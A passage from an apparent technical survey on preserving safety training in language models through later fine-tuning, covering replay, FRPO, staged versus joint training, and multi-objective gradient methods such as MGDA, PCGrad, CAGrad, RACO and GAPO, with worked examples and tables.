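A KL penalty usually averages over the prompts in the current training data. Here that average would be 0.016, even though the model now complies with half of all harmful requests. Even if one prompt in a hundred were harmful, those prompts would add only 0.013 to the average. A larger $\beta$ would slow the drift, but it would also slow learning of the new task.

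### From chat models to agents

Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it. The effect was smaller than with harmful data, but it meant that a developer could not assume safety training would survive a customer's later fine-tuning.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave safety training to a Mistral model and to Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with a range of settings. The further a model's response probabilities moved from those of its safety-trained version, the more its safety reward fell, though larger models lost less of that reward.

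Plaut expected to find the same pattern in agents but didn't. First, 27 models each attempted all 144 tasks in ToolEmu, the benchmark with simulated tools, which produced 3,888 transcripts. Two of these models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, also graded every transcript from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut then paired transcripts of the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points and used the pairs for DPO.

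The four models trained were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B. Their developers had already given them safety training, yet they averaged only 0.9 to 1.7 for safety on these tasks, mostly because they acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information. Plaut trained each model in five ways: on safety (S), on helpfulness (H), on safety and then helpfulness (S,H), on helpfulness and then safety (H,S), and on both at once. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing. The grader that hadn't scored a model's training data judged its results, so a model couldn't do well just by learning one grader's quirks.

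Plaut measures the persistence of safety as

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

The denominator is the safety gap between a model trained only on safety and one trained only on helpfulness. The numerator is the part of that gap that remains after a safety-trained model is then trained on helpfulness. If the safety scores were 2.5 for S, 1.0 for H and 2.26 for S,H, persistence would be $1.26/1.5 = 0.84$. A value of 0 means the second stage erased the whole gain, and 1 means it erased none of it. The persistence of helpfulness is the same measure with the two objectives swapped.

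| Model | Safety, $\beta$ = 0.05 | Safety, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Helpfulness, $\beta$ = 0.05 | Helpfulness, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training. The helpfulness gain almost vanished after later safety training, and the 95% confidence intervals for both of its averages include zero. The models therefore ended up fairly safe and less helpful, whichever training came first.

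Forgetting would normally favour whichever objective came last. Both stages used a DPO penalty for moving away from their starting model, which in the second stage was the safety-trained model. Plaut considers whether this penalty explains the result, but the safety stage changed the models far more despite having the same kind of penalty. Plaut guesses that safe and helpful behaviour overlap in agents, so safety training may produce a model that is already close to a local optimum for helpfulness.

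Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out. It deserves some weight, because weak helpfulness training would produce both halves of the table. Adding it after safety training would change little, giving a safety persistence near 1, and putting it before safety training would also change little, giving a helpfulness persistence near 0.

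### Why joint training did no better

Across all the training runs, safety gains came with proportional losses in helpfulness. A straight line fits these changes with $R^2 = 0.77$. Training on both objectives at once gave a result near the same line, even though the training data included transcripts from models that did well on both. One of these models, GPT-5.1, averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety.

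Plaut warns that the joint dataset was small, with 2,093 pairs from one grader and 3,580 from the other, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for each single objective. The joint runs made three passes through their data instead of one, which adds training steps but no new examples.

How Plaut chose the joint pairs may matter more than how many there were. In each pair, the two responses' average scores across both scales had to differ by at least 2 points. The highest possible average is 3, so the rejected response could average at most 1. An outright refusal (3 and 0) averages 1.5, and an unsafe success such as the made-up Metformin dose (1 and 3) averages 2, so neither could be the rejected response. The joint data therefore taught the models to avoid responses that were bad on both scales, but included few or no direct examples of preferring a careful solution to a refusal or an unsafe success.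 A smaller required gap would have included those comparisons.

So the straight line may fit this recipe better than agents in general. The study also covers only one benchmark and one training method, using small adapters on four models well behind the state of the art.

### Replaying safety examples

The most direct remedy for the missing safety gradient is to restore it by mixing some of the old safety examples into the new data, a method known as replay or rehearsal. This turns the second stage into a weighted sum with a small weight $w$ on safety. For example, mixing 100 safety examples with 20,000 others gives $w \approx 0.005$.

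Such a small weight can work because the safety gradient grows as the model becomes less safe. In the two-parameter example above, training on a harmful request paired with a refusal raises $d$ in proportion to $\sigma(u-d)$, the probability that the model complies. The gradient is negligible while the model is safe, but it is 28 times larger once that probability reaches one half.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples work best. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. A reward model scored the harmfulness of the responses to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). In early trials, refusals of harmful requests helped more than safe answers to harmful or innocent requests did. One of their selection methods therefore uses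 only such refusals and draws equally from every category of harm.

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random examples | Harm score, selected refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The number of examples matters more than how the developer picks them. By interpolation between the table's rows, 150 selected refusals do about as well as 205 random examples, and at 1,000 examples the two methods do almost equally well. Selection is still useful when safety examples are expensive to write or when too many of them cause other problems.

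The paper's main result, a 41% reduction in harm, comes from a different selection method at 100 examples, which Pham and colleagues ran only once. The method's score worsened from 1.39 at 100 examples to 1.44 at 150, so noise probably inflated the 41% figure. Pham and colleagues also write in the abstract that this took 0.05% additional data, but 100 examples out of 20,000 is 0.5%.

Too much replay makes the model refuse harmless requests. Pham and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). As they added safety examples, the refusal rate rose noticeably and each addition improved safety less. Their data consist mainly of ordinary instructions and refusals, so a model can lower its loss by refusing anything that resembles a harmful prompt. Adding prompts like those in XSTest to the training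 data, with helpful answers, would penalize that shortcut.

It is also unclear how much of this experiment concerns forgetting. "Llama 2 7B" normally refers to the version without chat or safety training, which has little safe behavior to lose. The main results may therefore show how few examples it takes to teach safety during fine-tuning. Pham and colleagues also tested models that had already learned to follow instructions. With 100 examples, selected refusals lowered the harm score of Llama 3 Instruct to 0.70, compared with 0.83 for randomly chosen ones.

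### Making the first stage more robust

Replay requires whoever does the later training to cooperate. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead change the safety stage, so that its results withstand ordinary fine-tuning by somebody else. They start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their version, FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward that any policy within a certain KL distance of the trained model could have. They show that this amounts to maximizing

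$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much low rewards count. When $\lambda$ is very large, the first term is just the average reward. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the worst responses dominate.

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 on 90% of its responses and 0 on the rest, while another earns 0.85 every time. The uneven policy has the higher average, 0.9, so ordinary GRPO favors it. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first term is 0.45 for the uneven policy and 0.85 for the steady one. The steady policy is safer to train further because later training can do damage by making existing bad responses more common, and the steady policy has hardly any.

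Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. GRPO and FRPO initially made the models about equally safe. After supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca or GSM8K, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. They also kept a higher safety reward in a wider test of 48 fine-tuning settings. Mistral still learned the new task with FRPO, scoring 56.2% on GSM8K after the mathematics training, compared with 55.5% with GRPO.

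A second experiment, on capability alone, shows how large the effect can be. A Qwen model was trained on mathematics with each method and then fine-tuned to write code.

| First-stage method | MATH500 before code training | MATH500 after | MBPP+ (coding) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda$ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, $\lambda$ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
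| FRPO, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

The best FRPO model kept 22 more points of mathematical accuracy than the GRPO model and learned to code just as well. The value of $\lambda$ matters, but a developer can estimate a good one without much searching. In theory, the best value is roughly the standard deviation of the rewards divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the KL distance to guard against. Rewards varied about ten times as much in the mathematics training as in the safety training, and the best $\lambda$ was also ten times as large (2 versus 0.2).

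The theory applies only if later training keeps the model within the KL limit on the first stage's prompts, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't enforce that limit. Sabbaghi and colleagues defend the assumption by measuring KL divergence in their fine-tuning runs. Most runs moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 per token. Beyond 0.3, helpfulness collapsed too, so a customer would have little reason to go further.

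FRPO doesn't remove a true conflict either. When Sabbaghi and colleagues followed the safety stage with reinforcement learning for helpfulness, every model became less safe. Smaller values of $\lambda$ preserved more safety but made the models slightly less helpful. Combining FRPO with replay, by adding new safe responses to 5% of the original safety prompts, preserved more safety than FRPO alone.

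### One stage, several stages or several teachers

Developers of large models disagree about whether to train on everything together. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes first training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and agentic search. These generate training data for a single model, which then learns reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says it uses a single stage because this balances the domains and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training.

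In the same report, the best strength for the KL penalty varied by domain, and mathematics could see better results with a weak penalty or none. A developer might therefore not rely on this penalty to prevent forgetting.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA argue for separate training stages in their paper *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by SFT and then by reinforcement learning in five stages: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. One reason is that a program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly but needs much longer to run and test code, so in a mixed batch the fast tasks wait for the slow ones. Separate stages also let them choose settings for each domain.

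They used no KL penalty and report that later stages rarely reduced earlier benchmark scores. On ArenaHard, which tests responses to open-ended requests, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.0 after SFT and 87.9 after all five stages, so mathematics and code training did not erase its gains from human preference training.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons why reinforcement learning should cause less forgetting than SFT. The model learns from its own responses, so old behaviour keeps appearing in the data as long as it still earns reward. The updates train the model to increase its reward rather than to copy a fixed text word for word, and many of the same qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, earn reward across domains. They also kept the prompts of different stages separate and trained general skills before specialized ones.

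These reasons apply less well to safety. A model practising mathematics sees no harmful requests, so it never samples a refusal of one. Wang and colleagues expect forgetting when two domains have similar prompts but sharply conflicting rewards, as with a dangerous chemistry question and an innocent one. Their preference stage includes harmlessness and comes first, so harmlessness could erode during the four later stages. The benchmarks they list for the finished models cover knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, code and tool use, but not safety. The two reports therefore contradict each other less directly than they seem to. NVIDIA's results show that capabilities can survive several stages, while DeepSeek gives forgetting as a reason for joint training but offers no staged run for comparison.

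Several reports from 2026 use a third method, in which specialist models train separately and then all teach one model at the same time. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) rejects joint reinforcement learning because it has to reconcile competing updates, and rejects training on one domain after another because the final model may depend on the order. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says that good results across domains were hard to get with joint reinforcement learning, even with careful balancing.

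The technique is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a teacher $T(x)$, chosen by the type of task, supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Apart from normalization, the student minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{T(x)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

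where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which combines twelve specialists, explains why the student should write the responses. If it only copied the teachers' texts, it would get no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes. The method aims to match the teachers and gives up the chance to surpass them, since the student receives no reward for doing better. *Motif 3* (2026) also leaves out rewards when it combines seven specialists, and it has no KL penalty toward a reference model.

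Distillation is still joint training, and the share of prompts that goes to each teacher acts as its weight. But each response has only one teacher, so the student doesn't have to balance two rewards for it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to the problem of capability and safety, with one teacher for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. This division should protect refusals in conversation, because the safety teacher supervises them until training ends. It's less clear what happens with an agentic request like the one to raise a patient's Metformin dose. It would probably go to the agentic teacher, so the student could learn to handle it safely only if that teacher already did.

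### Why the findings differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison can isolate the cause.

| Study | Later training | Harmful or risky prompts in later data | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Fixed, ordinary datasets | Few or none | Safety fell |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues, GRPO models | Fixed instructions or mathematics | Few or none | Safety fell |
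| Sabbaghi and colleagues, all models | The model's own responses, rewarded for helpfulness | Few or none | Safety fell |
| Plaut | Fixed pairs of agent transcripts | Yes, the same tasks | 84% of the gain survived |
| Wang and colleagues | The model's own responses, five stages | Few or none after the first stage | Capabilities mostly survived; no safety test |

Training a model on its own responses doesn't seem to be enough to prevent forgetting. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models for helpfulness this way, and the models still lost some of their safety, while Plaut's agents kept theirs with fixed data. The responses of Sabbaghi's models grew longer during training, including the harmful ones, which also became more detailed.

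The prompts are a better candidate explanation. Plaut used the same tasks for safety and for helpfulness, so the DPO penalty in the second stage applied in the situations where safety mattered. In the chat experiments, the later data included few such situations, as in the two-parameter example. Plaut's argument about the penalty shows that the prompts can't be the whole explanation, but running the second stage on unrelated agent tasks would test how much they contribute.

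How safety is defined probably matters too. In chat experiments, safe behaviour usually means refusing, which scores nothing for helpfulness, so training for helpfulness directly discourages it. An agent that asks for the missing dose already scores 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, so guessing could gain it only one more point.

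## How do Pareto gradient methods find updates that help both objectives?

Pareto gradient methods compute the gradients of both objectives at every step and choose new weights for them each time. A weighted sum keeps its weights fixed, so some of its steps raise one objective and lower the other even where a different step would raise both. Alternating and staged training use only one objective at each step.

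### The shortest weighted average

The gradients of the capability and safety objectives are $g_C = \nabla J_C(\theta)$ and $g_S = \nabla J_S(\theta)$. A small step $\eta d$ changes capability by about $\eta\, g_C \cdot d$ and safety by about $\eta\, g_S \cdot d$, so the task is to find a direction $d$ that makes both dot products positive.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Jean-Antoine Désidéri published it in 2012, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. For two objectives it solves

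$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big\lVert (1-\alpha)\,g_C + \alpha\, g_S \big\rVert^2$$

If both gradients are arrows from the origin, their weighted averages fill the straight segment between the two tips, and MGDA picks the point of that segment nearest the origin. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = \frac{g_C \cdot (g_C - g_S)}{\lVert g_C - g_S \rVert^2}$$

If this comes out below 0 or above 1, MGDA uses 0 or 1 instead.

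When $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the arrow $d$ to the nearest point is perpendicular to the segment, so $g_C \cdot d = g_S \cdot d$. Because $d$ is a weighted average of the two gradients, both dot products equal $d \cdot d = \lVert d \rVert^2$, so capability and safety rise at the same rate. When the nearest point is an end of the segment, say $g_C$, capability rises at the rate $\lVert g_C \rVert^2$ and safety rises at least as fast. If $d = 0$, the model is Pareto-critical and MGDA stops.

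Take $g_C = (1, 0)$ and $g_S = (-2, 1)$. Their dot product is $-2$, so they conflict. The equal-weight direction is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which changes capability at a rate of $-0.5$ and safety at a rate of $1.5$. MGDA computes $\alpha = 3/10$ and gets

$$d = 0.7\,(1, 0) + 0.3\,(-2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3)$$

which raises both at a rate of 0.1. A weighted sum would also have raised both here, but only with a safety weight between 0.286 and 0.333. MGDA finds a weight in that band without a search, and finds a new one when the gradients change.

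The equal-weight step raises the average of the two scores five times as fast as the MGDA step. Part of that difference comes from MGDA's shorter vector, but the equal-weight step is still more than twice as fast when both are rescaled to the same length. The remaining difference comes from the conflict between the objectives, because no other direction of the same length gives a larger gain to whichever objective gains less.

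The slow step can still be worth taking. In an earlier example, a model gave the best of its three responses only 1% of the time, and weighting the two objectives equally made it less capable at first. Suppose each response has one parameter that raises or lowers its probability. MGDA's direction raises the parameter of the rare best response and lowers the other two, which is what a developer would want. But for the same distance moved, capability rises 26 times more slowly than it would along the capability gradient.

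### PCGrad and CAGrad

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. If the dot product of the gradients is positive or zero, PCGrad simply adds them. Otherwise it first removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

$$g_C' = g_C - \frac{g_C \cdot g_S}{\lVert g_S \rVert^2}\, g_S, \qquad g_S' = g_S - \frac{g_S \cdot g_C}{\lVert g_C \rVert^2}\, g_C$$

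In the example, $g_C' = (0.2, 0.4)$ and $g_S' = (0, 1)$. Their sum, $(0.2, 1.4)$, raises capability at a rate of 0.2 and safety at a rate of 1. In general, if $\phi$ is the angle between two conflicting gradients, PCGrad raises capability at the rate $\lVert g_C \rVert^2 \sin^2 \phi$ and safety at the rate $\lVert g_S \rVert^2 \sin^2 \phi$. The objective with the longer gradient gains more, and both gains approach zero as the gradients approach opposite directions.

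*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad's projection amounts to rescaling the losses at each step. In this example, PCGrad multiplies the capability gradient by 3 and the safety gradient by 1.4. This gives safety 32% of the total weight, which again falls inside the narrow range that helps both objectives.

Conflict between gradients does not by itself justify changing the update. Yu and colleagues point out that the plain gradient already follows the sum of the objectives correctly, even if one of them gets worse. They attribute the problem to a combination of conflict, very unequal gradient lengths and sharp curvature, in which an ordinary step gains less on the dominant objective than the gradient predicts and loses more on the other. They prove that under these conditions one PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as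 one plain step, provided the learning rate is at least $2/K$, where $K$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient of the total loss can change. But their convergence theorem requires a learning rate of at most $1/K$, so no learning rate satisfies both theorems. The first theorem describes training in which the plain steps are already too long, a problem that a smaller learning rate might also fix.

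CAGrad, from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), stays closer to the weighted sum. It starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the direction that does most for whichever objective gains least:

$$\max_d\; \min\big(g_C \cdot d,\; g_S \cdot d\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d - g_0 \rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert$$

The number $c$ sets the size of the search region. With $c = 0$ the result is the plain average, and as $c$ grows very large the direction approaches MGDA's. The solution is $g_0$ plus a correction of length $c \lVert g_0 \rVert$ along another weighted average of the two gradients. In the example, the whole correction points along $g_C$ because capability is the objective doing worse.

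These are the rates of change per unit of distance moved:

| Method | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | −0.71 | 2.12 |
| CAGrad, $c$ = 0.4 | −0.40 | 1.71 |
| CAGrad, $c$ = 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| PCGrad | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| MGDA | 0.32 | 0.32 |

CAGrad with a small $c$ reduces the damage to capability but doesn't prevent it. In this example, CAGrad helps both objectives only when $c$ is above 0.71.

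### RACO, step by step

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to language models. Its method, RACO, uses DPO losses instead of reward models. It needs pairs of responses labelled separately for each objective, so the preferred response for helpfulness may be the rejected one for harmlessness. The developer also supplies weights $w_C$ and $w_S$ that add up to 1. Let $g_C$ and $g_S$ now be the directions that lower the two DPO losses fastest. Each training step goes as follows.

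1. Compute both gradients on a batch, and from them the weighted gradient $g_0 = w_C\, g_C + w_S\, g_S$.
2. Find correction weights $p_C$ and $p_S$, which are not negative and add up to 1, by minimizing $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert\, \lVert G_p \rVert$, where $G_p = p_C\, g_C + p_S\, g_S$. This is CAGrad's search in another form, and for two objectives it comes down to a quadratic equation.
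3. Clip each correction weight so that it doesn't exceed the developer's weight: $\tilde p_C = \min(p_C, w_C)$ and $\tilde p_S = \min(p_S, w_S)$.
4. Form $\tilde G = \tilde p_C\, g_C + \tilde p_S\, g_S$, rescale it to the length $c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert$, and add it to $g_0$.
5. Move the parameters by $\eta$ times the result.

The clipping is new to CAGrad. Without it, CAGrad protects whichever objective is losing, even one the developer cares little about. Chen and colleagues found that unclipped CAGrad often gave most of the correction to the less important objective.

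Clipping doesn't always prevent this. The rescaling in the fourth step restores the full length of the correction, so clipping changes only the proportions of the mixture and has no effect when the whole correction goes to one objective. In the running example, suppose the developer gives capability a weight of only 0.05 and uses $c = 0.4$, the value that Chen and colleagues chose for two of their models. The whole correction goes to capability. Clipping cuts capability's weight in the correction from 1 to 0.05, and rescaling undoes the cut. In the final step, the capability gradient makes up 48% of the total weight.

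### What RACO's guarantees deliver

Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is Pareto-critical and also a critical point of the weighted loss $w_C L_C + w_S L_S$. Because $c$ is below 1, the correction is always shorter than the weighted gradient $g_0$ and can't cancel it, so the updates vanish only where $g_0$ does. Ordinary training on the weighted loss stops at the same kind of point, so if RACO produces a better model, the advantage must come from the path it takes, the local solution that path leads to, or where it is when training ends.

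The proof also isn't evidence for this particular correction, because it uses only the correction's length and would hold equally well for corrections in random directions. Its bound on the squared gradient after a given number of steps is proportional to $1/(1-c^2)$, so the bound is smallest with no correction ($c = 0$). It is 1.2 times as large at $c = 0.4$ and 2.8 times as large at $c = 0.8$.

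According to a second theorem, clipping makes training on two objectives faster than with unclipped CAGrad, as measured by the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss per step. The guaranteed decrease is larger the more closely the correction lines up with $g_0$. It would be largest for a correction exactly along $g_0$, which is ordinary weighted training with a larger learning rate.

A toy problem in the same paper shows both results at work. Two objectives disagree about every pair of responses, and the developer's weights are 0.05 and 0.95. These are the losses:

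| Update | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Clipped CAGrad, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Clipped CAGrad, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Clipped CAGrad is ahead after one step, mainly because its step is nearly twice as long as the plain weighted sum's. After 100 steps, the plain weighted sum is ahead and has almost reached the lowest possible weighted loss, about 0.20.

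All three models in the last rows are on the Pareto front, to within rounding. A plain weighted sum trained to convergence would reach CAGrad's point with a weight of about 0.17 on the first objective, and clipped CAGrad's with about 0.11. So in this problem the correction doesn't produce a better trade-off, but it holds the model for a while at a more even compromise than the developer asked for. This temporary effect could still matter in practice, because developers usually stop training a language model long before it converges, and because a large network has many local solutions, while this problem has only one.

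### Stopping too early

MGDA and PCGrad have the opposite weakness. They can stop at Pareto-critical points that no developer would choose.

For the losses used earlier, $L_C = \tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and $L_S = \tfrac12(x+1)^2$, every $x$ from $-1$ to $1$ is Pareto-optimal. The gradients point in opposite directions between these endpoints, so MGDA doesn't move if it starts there. If it starts at $x = 3$, it stops at $x = 1$, the best point for capability, and if it starts at $x = -3$, it stops at $x = -1$, the best point for safety. The starting point therefore determines the compromise, and the developer has no weight to adjust.

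This is a problem for safety training, which usually starts from a capable model. If earlier training had fully maximized $J_C$, $g_C$ would be zero and MGDA would not update the model at all, however unsafe it was. That would be consistent with MGDA's rule, because any step that makes the model safer might reduce its capability. In practice the gradient is never exactly zero, but a short $g_C$ gives a short step.

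Lin and colleagues also ran MGDA ten times on the synthetic problem with a dented front described earlier. The runs found only solutions in the middle of the front, which weighted sums had missed. This fits with the balanced solutions that Hu and colleagues got from MGDA on robot data. MGDA can settle in a dent because it needs only a critical point. RACO can't be expected to settle there, because each of its steps lowers the weighted loss when the gradients are exact and the learning rate is small enough.

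A Pareto-critical model may also be bad on both objectives. Suppose a model almost always gives a response that scores 0.3 on both objectives, and almost never gives one that scores 1 on both. Both gradients are then close to zero, because each is proportional to the probability of the better response. MGDA barely changes the model, although a far better one exists. A weighted sum would get stuck there too, so this doesn't favor either method, but it makes a guarantee of reaching a critical point less useful.

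### Noise and Adam

All of these formulas assume exact gradients, but training estimates gradients from small batches. This does little harm to a weighted sum, because the estimates are right on average and so is their weighted sum. MGDA, however, computes its weights from the same noisy gradients. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) explains that this biases the weights and therefore the update direction.

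The bias can be large enough that the average step harms one of the objectives. Keep $g_C = (1, 0)$, and suppose the safety gradient estimated from a batch is $(-2, 3)$ half the time and $(-2, -1)$ the other half. These estimates average to the true safety gradient, $(-2, 1)$. MGDA's direction is $(0.5, 0.5)$ on the first kind of batch and $(0.1, -0.3)$ on the second, which average to $(0.3, 0.1)$. Measured against the true gradients, this average step raises capability at a rate of 0.3 but lowers safety at a rate of 0.5, even though MGDA's direction on every batch seemed to help both objectives.

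Larger batches reduce the bias. Averaging the gradients over many steps before computing the weights also reduces it, but the average then includes gradients computed at older parameter values. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* lists several stochastic versions of MGDA with convergence proofs, including one by Liu and Vicente, who also analysed alternating training. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026).

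Yu and colleagues argue that sampling noise keeps PCGrad from getting stuck, because two batch gradients are hardly ever exactly opposed, even where the true gradients are.

The optimizer can also undo the guarantee. Yu and colleagues recommend passing PCGrad's result to Adam in place of the usual gradient, but Adam rescales the step separately for each parameter. Its first step keeps only the signs and moves every parameter by the same amount. MGDA's direction $(0.1, 0.3)$ and PCGrad's direction would both become $(1, 1)$, which raises capability but changes safety at a rate of $-2 + 1 = -1$. Later steps depend on the history of the gradients, but nothing in Adam preserves a direction that helps both objectives.

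### GAPO: rescaling the gradients first

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied MGDA to RLHF in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, combining it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They see two faults in plain MGDA. It improves both objectives at equal rates, which holds back an objective with much room to improve when the other has little left, and the objective with the shorter gradient dominates the update direction.

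Suppose capability training has nearly converged, with $g_C = (0.1, 0)$, while $g_S = (0, 1)$. The two gradients don't conflict, yet MGDA puts 99% of the weight on capability, and both objectives rise at a rate of only 0.01.

Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by a power $p$ of its own length before looking for the shortest average:

$$g_C^N = \frac{g_C}{\lVert g_C \rVert^p}, \qquad g_S^N = \frac{g_S}{\lVert g_S \rVert^p}$$

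Li and colleagues prove that each objective then improves in proportion to the $p$-th power of its gradient's length, as long as both get a positive weight. In the example, $p = 1$ gives rates of 0.05 for capability and 0.5 for safety, and $p = 2$ gives 0.01 and 0.99.

GAPO is simpler with two objectives. When $p = 1$, both rescaled gradients have length 1, so their shortest weighted average always gives them equal weights and no minimization is needed. When $p = 2$ and the gradients conflict, GAPO moves in the same direction as PCGrad, because both methods make each objective's gain proportional to the squared length of its gradient.

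According to the abstract, GAPO converges toward a Pareto-optimal solution, but the theorems support only the weaker claim that a small enough step helps both objectives until the model is Pareto-critical.

A variant called P-GAPO lets the developer choose the weights $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_S$. It moves along

$$\lambda_C \frac{g_C}{\lVert g_C \rVert} + \lambda_S \frac{g_S}{\lVert g_S \rVert}$$

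and no longer looks for a direction that helps both. In the running example, with $g_C = (1, 0)$ and $g_S = (-2, 1)$, a safety weight of 0.8 makes capability fall. Unequal weights also leave the method without a compromise to settle on, since two vectors of different lengths can't cancel. With the losses $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x+1)^2$, any safety weight above 0.5 takes $x$ all the way to $-1$, whether the weight is 0.6 or 0.9. Batch noise softens this. If the noise is much larger than the gradient, dividing by the measured length is close to dividing by a constant, and P-GAPO behaves like a weighted sum.

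The paper's appendix gives a different update for GAPO, in which the computed weights multiply the original losses instead of the rescaled gradients. For $p = 1$ and two objectives, this update uses an equally weighted sum of the losses. To explain why GAPO outscored plain MGDA in the paper's tests, one would first need to know which of the two rules the code implements.

### The cost of separate gradients, and how PAMA avoids it

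The methods above need a separate gradient for each objective, while a weighted sum needs only the gradient of the combined loss. They also have to keep both gradients in memory until they have computed the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per number, each gradient takes 14 gigabytes. Each gradient also needs its own backward pass, the part of the calculation that traces a loss back to the parameters. Sener and Koltun note that this roughly multiplies training time by the number of tasks.

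Combining the gradients takes comparatively little compute, because with two objectives the weights that MGDA, PCGrad and RACO apply to the gradients depend on only three dot products, $g_C \cdot g_C$, $g_S \cdot g_S$ and $g_C \cdot g_S$.

Sener and Koltun reduce computation by replacing the gradients with respect to the shared parameters with gradients with respect to the shared layers' output, which are much smaller and take a single backward pass. This suits networks with a separate output layer for each task, but is less suited to a chat model, where both objectives are measured on the same output. Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the model's last layer, but a combination that improves both objectives when applied to that layer may worsen one of them when applied to the others.

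He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid separate gradients altogether. Their method, PAMA, works with advantages. The advantage of a response (or of a single token) is how much better it scored than expected, and PPO uses it to decide how strongly to reinforce that response. PAMA computes an advantage for each objective, $A_C$ and $A_S$, and sets negative ones to zero. It then replaces MGDA's problem with an upper bound:

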